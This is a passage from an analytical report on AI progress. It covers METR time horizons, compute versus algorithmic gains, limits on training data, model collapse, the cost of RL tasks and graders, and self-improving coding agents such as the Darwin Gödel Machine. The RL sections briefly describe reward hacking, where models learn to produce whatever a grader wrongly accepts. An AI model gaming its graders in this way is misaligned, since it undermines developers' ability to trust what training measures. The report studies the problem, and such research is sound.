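With T = 5, for example, the gap almost doubles each year. Work horizons would still grow exponentially, but with a longer doubling time. They would be levelling off only if T itself kept getting longer.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough estimate of T. Applying METR's formula separately to each month gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March | October | Growth in seven months | Doubling time |
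|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6-fold | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

At METR's November pace, horizons grow 3.8-fold in seven months. Horizons at OpenAI grew about that fast at a 35% success rate, somewhat more slowly at 50%, and far more slowly at 80%. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but the length of task they could reliably finish hardly changed.

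This agrees with Naam, who finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict, and concludes that the gap is widening every month. That holds for the 80% horizon, but Naam applies it to AI capabilities in general, which the rates for long tasks do not support. On METR's own benchmark, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the slow growth in dependability may be specific to real work.

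An error of a few percentage points would substantially change the estimated growth of the 50% horizon. If the October success rates were six points higher, that horizon would have grown about as fast as METR's. The kinds of task that researchers delegate also changed during the year, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. If the success rates for different types of work applied here, moving a tenth of all tasks from complex inference coding to checks on training runs would raise the overall success rate by five points, even if the agents did not improve. A shift toward harder tasks is just as plausible. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

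The 80% estimate is the least reliable, because it depends on extending a curve from two points to much shorter tasks. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon without slowing its growth. But if researchers made more ambitious requests over time and a larger share of them were impossible, the 80% horizon could stay flat while the agents improved.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains with very different horizons, which fits a constant gap between benchmarks and real work, but those domains were also measured with benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up since 2023 may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. If it doesn't, the gap between those tasks and most benchmark tasks would widen.

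Slow progress in reliability would limit how much research AI systems can do without supervision. If a project has ten consecutive steps and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each, it will finish the project only 11% of the time unless somebody catches its mistakes. Still, OpenAI's success rates for long tasks are strong evidence that capability on real work was growing quickly in 2026. Two months of data cannot show whether that growth was exponential or had already begun to slow.

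## Accounts of inputs: compute, money and algorithms

AI companies have put more chips and money into AI in almost every year since the start of METR's record of time horizons. If this increase produced most of the growth in capabilities, that growth will slow when spending does. Better methods could keep it going for longer, though finding them also takes chips.

### How fast the inputs have grown

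Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The clusters of chips used for training grew more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the computing power of the leading clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Training compute grew faster than the clusters partly because developers spent longer on each run, but they cannot keep lengthening runs forever.

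According to Todd's early 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue has grown even faster.

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, 2010 to 2024 | 4- to 5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of leading clusters, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5-fold | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost of leading clusters, 2019 to 2025 | 2-fold | Pilz and colleagues |
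| All AI chips installed worldwide, since 2022 | about 3.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Corporate investment in AI, 2025 | more than 2-fold | Stanford HAI |
| Revenue of frontier developers, 2024 | 3.2-fold | Todd |
| Revenue of frontier developers, 2025 | 4.7-fold | Todd |
| Revenue of frontier developers, early 2026 | 8-fold (annualised) | Todd |

The revenue figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, appear to show growth accelerating, but this could happen without either of the two main companies growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company earns $4 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd therefore expected either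 a new, faster trend or a return to OpenAI's pace once Anthropic ran out of market share to take.

How much compute a budget buys also depends on the price of chips. The price of renting compute used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. A company that doubles its budget gets 2.9 times as much compute if prices fall by 30%, but only 1.5 times as much if they rise by 30%. The increase may be temporary, but it is an early sign that demand was growing faster than the supply of chips.

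### Splitting growth between compute and algorithms

The Rosetta Stone paper by Epoch AI separates the two sources with a simple equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability on a scale built from many benchmarks, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. The paper estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168.

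Given k, the paper calculated b for every model whose training compute was public or could be estimated. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, so algorithms contributed a little over half of the increase. The remainder implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with the estimate in the table above.

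The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on which Llama family supplies k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | Share of capability growth from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 73% |

According to the paper, the Llama 3.1 result is suspect, but there was no strong reason to exclude it. The share in the last column, calculated from the paper's figures, varies much less than the efficiency gain. A lower k makes a given amount of algorithmic progress equivalent to more compute, but most of the change in the efficiency gain comes from the unit of measurement.

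The paper also converts its scale into time horizons. An annual rise of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, horizons would triple each year, doubling every seven and a half months. This slower pace would roughly match the one METR first reported in 2025.

Algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote this in statements accompanying *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presented Anthropic's internal measurements in December. A Chinese-language report on those statements, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than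 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

These training runs are small compared with the earlier trend. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from there, the largest runs would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 operations by March 2026, at least 13 times what most Claude models used.

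A rough calculation suggests that algorithms supplied about 80% of the gain in capability between GPT-4 and March 2026. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the trend would have reached about 2.97 by March 2026. At the average k, the rise from GPT-4 to that level is equivalent to a 3,500-fold increase in compute. A Claude model on that trend, trained with 10^26 operations, used only five times as much compute as GPT-4, so algorithms would have had to supply the equivalent of the remaining 700-fold increase, or about ninefold a year. The 80% share fits Kaplan's word "dominated", and ninefold is well within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 50. The two accounts are compatible, though the calculation extends a scale fitted to older models.

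The statement covers most Claude models, but the exceptions may be the most important ones. A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov says Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Todd had noticed that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. The biggest jump in Claude's capabilities in 2026 may therefore have come partly from a large increase in compute.

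Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and generate training data. A model that takes little compute to train can still depend on a great deal of compute used beforehand.

### Why the two sources are hard to separate

The Rosetta Stone equation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but by removing important innovations from small models one at a time, the team could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain.

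Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of language network, with transformers, the type that nearly all language models now use. Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows, so their advantage also grows. With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from this change.

For example, suppose a new method's advantage is proportional to F^0.2. If training runs become 100,000 times as large, that advantage grows tenfold. Anyone who measures efficiency at the frontier will record steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody has discovered anything since. The method and the additional chips produced this gain together, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

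Small-scale experiments also suggest slower progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training methods from different years with public datasets from different years. With up to 10^19 operations per model, better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better models and training methods improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with sixfold a year in the Rosetta Stone paper.

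Scale explains only part of that difference, since Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the companies' unpublished methods. They also think efficiency is the wrong way to value much of the work on models. Many innovations keep training stable on huge clusters or stop it from running out of memory. A large training run would fail without them, though they may save no compute in a small one.

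Scale-dependent algorithms matter most for predicting what happens if AI does the research but the stock of chips is fixed, because they can make estimates of r, the returns to research effort, too high for that case. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the error is probably small, because companies likely compare each new model with one from only a few months or a year earlier.

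Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. For a fairer test, the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, so the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold.

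Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, the correction lowers it by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, which would turn an acceleration into a slowdown in the basic growth model. Only companies have the data to replace these invented numbers, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

Chips also affect algorithmic progress through research, because somebody has to test each new idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

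software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution to the research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips too, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to under 50%. Because this argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, settling it requires figures for research compute over several years. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company has begun to report.

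### What happens if compute growth slows

The calculation that gave a doubling time of seven and a half months assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model with nearly the opposite assumption, that a developer's investment in compute also drives its algorithmic progress.

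The reasoning resembles the steady-growth result in the theory of research, that algorithms improve at a constant rate only while research inputs keep growing. Compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the paper concludes that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon eventually takes twice as long to double.

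The paper then uses OpenAI's projections, in which the company's compute grows more slowly than in the past. Under these projections, models reach an 80% time horizon of one month seven years later than they would if the old trend continued.

The model assumes there is no software-only acceleration, so its results are not evidence against one. It also assumes a constant relation between compute and horizons, and that relation has changed. Horizons recently grew about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on the long-run trend, without a matching increase in the growth of training compute. A compute slowdown could still delay progress, as in the paper, but the delay would be shorter. If the 80% horizon of the leading models is about 5 hours, a horizon of one working month is five doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in 18 months. Halving the growth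 rate would add another 18 months, compared with almost three years if each doubling took seven months before the slowdown.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

Compute for reinforcement learning can grow much faster while its share of training compute is rising than after that share levels off, and the forecast of a return to slower growth depends on this difference. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and the share rises from 1% to 50% in 18 months, compute for reinforcement learning grows 400-fold in that time. If the share then stays at 50%, it grows only eightfold over the next 18 months.

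Pretraining loss helps show how large the boost was. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan's article compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
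| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by 22 points in less than a year with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Claude shows the same pattern to a smaller degree, with three successive Sonnet models having the same loss, 0.279, while their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5.

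Simply adding more reinforcement learning may bring only modest gains. OpenAI said that it used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and the AECI rose by 6.5 points. At that rate, fourfold growth in compute each year would add only about 4 points a year. One pair of models is weak evidence for this rate, especially since methods also improved, but it supports the idea that capability growth in 2024 and 2025 depended on an increase in reinforcement learning that developers cannot repeat.

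In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that reasoning training might stop growing so rapidly within about a year, when it caught up with total training compute. The boost from reasoning training has lasted longer than this reasoning suggests, as METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026.

Differences between companies may explain part of the delay. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the industry had not sped up twice. OpenAI's progress on the ECI became about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The two companies may each have sped up once, at different times, because of large-scale reinforcement learning, and then led the industry. However, OpenAI's progress continued at roughly the same faster rate after its speed-up,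 whereas it should have slowed again by then if the boost had been temporary. The data on individual companies are sparse.

Pretraining also started to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss, which is on a different scale, fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225, and its AECI score was almost 7 points higher than Fable 5.2's.

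This too could be a one-off gain. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused compute at once. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact, and the company acknowledges that its test sample is small. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores, so a fast fall in loss does not translate directly into faster growth in capability.

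The mechanism behind the temporary-boost argument is therefore sound, but predictions based on it have been poor on timing. Developers found a second source of growth before the first had clearly run out. If the improvement in pretraining is also a catch-up, both could fade in 2027, and horizons would grow more slowly unless AI's own contribution to research compensated.

### Power, chips and debt

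In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each physical constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Production of chips | 9 × 10^29 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

Power was the tightest of these limits, but it still allowed a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's figures are central estimates with wide ranges. A run of that size would require companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Pilz and colleagues extended the trend for individual clusters to 2030, when the leading one would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. The leading cluster in March 2025 cost $7 billion and needed 0.3 gigawatts.

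Going by Anthropic's disclosure, most of its 2026 models used at most 1/2,000 of the training compute that the projected power limit would allow. Even if the compute in its training runs grew fourfold every year, they would take five and a half years to reach that limit. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. A shortage of power for a single giant run is therefore unlikely to stop growth soon.

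The same shortage could still limit the total number of chips in use, which determines how many experiments companies can run and how many customers they can serve. Todd thought Anthropic could not sustain its growth in early 2026, partly because not enough compute was available. Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) that electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre, so companies can afford expensive alternatives such as their own gas turbines. Chip supply is harder to expand quickly because chip factories take years to build.

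Money will probably limit growth sooner than either. If the cost of leading clusters keeps doubling each year, revenue has to keep growing quickly to pay for them. Companies have begun to borrow heavily. In 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, and Meta arranged $27 billion of outside financing for one data centre in Louisiana.

Debt lets companies buy chips before they have earned the money, but it also makes a slowdown more abrupt. For example, a company that earns $100 billion and borrows $50 billion can spend $150 billion. If its revenue grows by 50% the next year but worried lenders stop lending, it can still spend only $150 billion, so its spending does not grow. On Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, growth in time horizons would eventually slow too.

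### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

Export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the best American chips since 2022. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI clusters and China about 15%. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, a smaller gap than would be expected if compute were all that mattered.

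The growth rates imply a short lag even for developers with much less compute, though people often take such a lag as evidence that compute matters little. Suppose Chinese developers have the same algorithms as American ones and a fifth of the training compute. At the Rosetta Stone rates, effective compute grows about 27-fold a year, so a fivefold disadvantage would put them about six months behind. If only training compute contributed to progress, at 4.5-fold a year, the lag would be nearly 13 months. The observed lag is consistent with both inputs mattering and algorithms spreading quickly between countries.

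The comparison is less informative because Chinese developers have not worked independently of American ones. They read American research and can train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some Chinese developers also rent chips abroad or obtain smuggled ones, so their real disadvantage in computing power may be smaller than fivefold. Their models may also do better on public benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

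DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how little compute a developer can need to follow larger companies. It took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and was the better model. That implies an efficiency gain of at least 2.8-fold a year since GPT-4's release. But DeepSeek already knew which approaches had worked at larger companies and did not have to run the failed experiments behind them. If American developers had no more compute than Chinese ones, there would be fewer proven approaches to copy, and both might progress more slowly.

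## Accounts of inputs: data and training tasks

Developers can buy more chips, but the public internet holds only so much human writing. This could limit pretraining because of scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A token is a fragment of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. If D stops growing, the last term stays the same however large the model becomes, and loss levels off at a minimum that depends on the data.

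Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, demand for text doubles each year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues put the growth of web text at only 3% a year in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

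### The stock of human writing

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this demand with the supply. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, of which developers could use 10% to 40% without making their models much worse. They also allowed for a three- to fivefold gain from training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year, so the researchers expected the largest to match the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

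In late 2026 the largest published datasets are still far below that limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion, which would have grown to 58 trillion in two years at the forecast rate. The leading American companies rarely publish such figures, but their dataset sizes can be roughly estimated from compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 took, needs about 18 trillion tokens. If datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from 32 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they would reach 300 trillion in early 2029, so the forecast still looks reasonable.

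However, the 300 trillion includes the allowance for repetition. Without it, only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text remain, and a developer with 32 trillion may already have a third to a half of them. Private messages and closed platforms could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would delay the limit by only a year and a half, and said that using the data would gravely violate people's privacy.

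### Repeating and rewriting text

An epoch is one pass through a dataset. Research from 2023, summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found that training for up to four epochs did almost no harm, and that useful gains continued until about 16 epochs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on repeated and fresh text to measure the difference. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after R epochs:

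R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives roughly five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Chai and Xiong also found that, with a fixed amount of text, it was best to increase model size and epochs together up to about a certain ceiling, beyond which more compute made the predicted loss worse. For 500 million distinct tokens, the ceiling was 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. If the same proportions held, 60 trillion distinct tokens would support a run of nearly 4 × 10^28 operations, several hundred times what most Claude models of 2026 used. That is a very long extrapolation, because the largest model behind the estimate had 361 million parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that repeating data harms larger models more than smaller ones.

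Better training methods can raise the limit that the supply of text places on capability. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens and found that with standard methods the models eventually overfitted, learning the training text too closely and getting worse at predicting new text. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Loss still approached a floor. If demand for text doubles each year, a fivefold reduction in the text needed postpones that limit by a little over two years.

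Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small model to rephrase web pages or turn them into exercises for training a second model, the student. They rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the student had not yet learned. For students of up to 2 billion parameters, this made the original text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition did. The rewriting model had learned from far more text than the students saw, so its rewrites may have added knowledge that was not in the source, although the reward for faithfulness discouraged this.

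The mix of training data also affects how quickly a model learns. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic (model-written) text and mixtures of the two. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks that a model wrote from scratch were worse when used alone.

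Synthetic text is already a large part of some training sets. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly rephrased web pages, in a mix of 20 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, gives about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in training runs of 15 to 22 trillion. Its developers found that synthetic text at that scale easily falls into a few repetitive patterns, so variety was the main constraint. They did not check most of the mathematical solutions or run the code, because strict filtering would have reduced variety. Developers can generate as many tokens as they will pay for, but the useful variety in them grows more slowly.

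### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output could make the next model worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage in them, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

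Training on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. In later generations trained without any real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in a share q of documents, a sample of M documents misses it with probability

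(1 − q)^M

If a fact appears in one document per thousand, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, the next model never sees the fact, and later generations cannot recover it from that model's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that real datasets accumulate because developers keep old text when new text appears. They trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Loss rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to that data.

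They also proved a version of this for linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the data and adds error in proportion to 1/i². The total error therefore stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

Keeping the real text was essential. When the team enlarged the dataset at the same rate using only synthetic text, the models still got worse, though more slowly. An image model deteriorated slowly even with accumulation. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), later theory shows that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. After a single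 round of training, Kang and colleagues found no such decline with rephrased text but saw signs of it in mixtures with invented textbooks.

Collapse is therefore a danger for careless developers but is unlikely to cause a general slowdown, because companies can keep their human text and select what they add. These steps can prevent decline, but a model can learn something new from its own output only if something separates good output from bad. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset. *NOVA* (2026) proves that, even with checking, training on early successes can narrow a model's output until it stops exploring alternatives.

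### Who builds the tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly. Each task needs instructions, an environment such as a code repository or a simulated website, and a grader, usually a program or a language model, to score the attempts. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, AI companies build some tasks themselves and buy others from specialised start-ups, or from older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge that can quickly find large numbers of experts.

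Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and that complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000.

Training on a task may cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each use of a task involves 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 in total. Five uses over the task's life would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that buyers should pay for quality, but the estimate is sound if the assumptions hold.

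A task also has to be the right difficulty. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance falls to 6%. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. As models improve, developers therefore have to keep replacing their tasks with harder ones, which usually take longer to build and check.

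Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more training tasks. Builders need many rounds of testing to close the loopholes that allow reward hacking. Managing experts is harder than finding them, and one researcher worried about how to stop contractors from using language models to do the work. Another said that many AI-written copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

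Companies publish little about how much of this work AI now does. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that models would struggle to build good training environments mostly on their own, and expected their contribution to grow gradually. It thought that growth could in principle become superexponential if AI systems generated their own environments. Models have improved since, but METR's tests in November 2026 suggest that people are still needed. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and designing an evaluation is similar to designing a training task.

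### Why fields with cheap checking improve faster

Training is cheaper on tasks that a program can check automatically. A program can test 64 pieces of code for almost nothing. If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs half an hour to judge a research proposal, judging 64 attempts would cost $3,200, nearly seven times Mechanize's estimate for the compute.

Developers can instead use a language model as the grader, but even a small error rate matters when tasks are hard. The table shows the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong if the grader passes every correct attempt and a few incorrect ones.

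| Model's true success rate | Grader passes 2% of wrong attempts | Grader passes 10% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 49% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 95% |

A grader that works well on easy tasks can therefore reward mostly wrong answers on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are the most likely to teach it something new. The grader's errors are also rarely random, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. This fits Epoch AI's finding that acceleration was clearest in mathematics and programming, where answers are often easier to check.

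How much this holds back other fields depends on how well skills transfer. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which models excel at everything people put into a training environment but still fall short at real work. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, suggests that models' poor judgement and inability to check their own work might keep holding progress back, but says it is hard to predict for how long. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities.

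Even code is only partly checkable, because tests do not measure how well a program is designed. Developers could also write graders for design quality, but someone would first have to decide what good design is.

### Whether people's contribution is shrinking

People now write a smaller share of the text in some training sets, yet companies are paying more for human expertise. Snorkel AI, which sells training data, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year, according to 姚's *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach AI models to do their jobs. Snorkel's growth may partly come from customers it won from competitors, but Barber and Denain also report that spending on environments is rising quickly.

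Each hour of expert work now produces more data. In a project that 姚 describes, software did most of the labelling. Specialists at a New York cancer centre wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and refined them by testing them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified patients with 93% accuracy, and the centre now uses it to screen candidates for clinical trials.

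The amounts are still small beside the cost of compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected compute spending on research and development for 2026 was about $19 billion. But an input that makes up a small share of the cost can limit progress if nothing can replace it.

In some fields, AI systems can train with almost no human contribution. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, could learn board games by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs comes close, although someone still has to choose which problems are worth solving. In AI research, a program can measure whether a new training method lowers loss, so AI systems could practise that part of the work with little human help. But checking whether a result matters, or will hold at a larger scale, is slower and more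 expensive, so growth without human labour would depend on AI systems learning to make those judgements from far fewer examples.

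## Controlled experiments: self-improving systems and trials of AI assistance

Researchers can run small experiments to test whether AI systems keep improving without human help. They give a system a goal, a way to score its attempts and a limited budget, then leave it to work. If AI research without people would level off, signs of it might appear first in these experiments, though progress can also level off because of an experiment's design.

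### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code.

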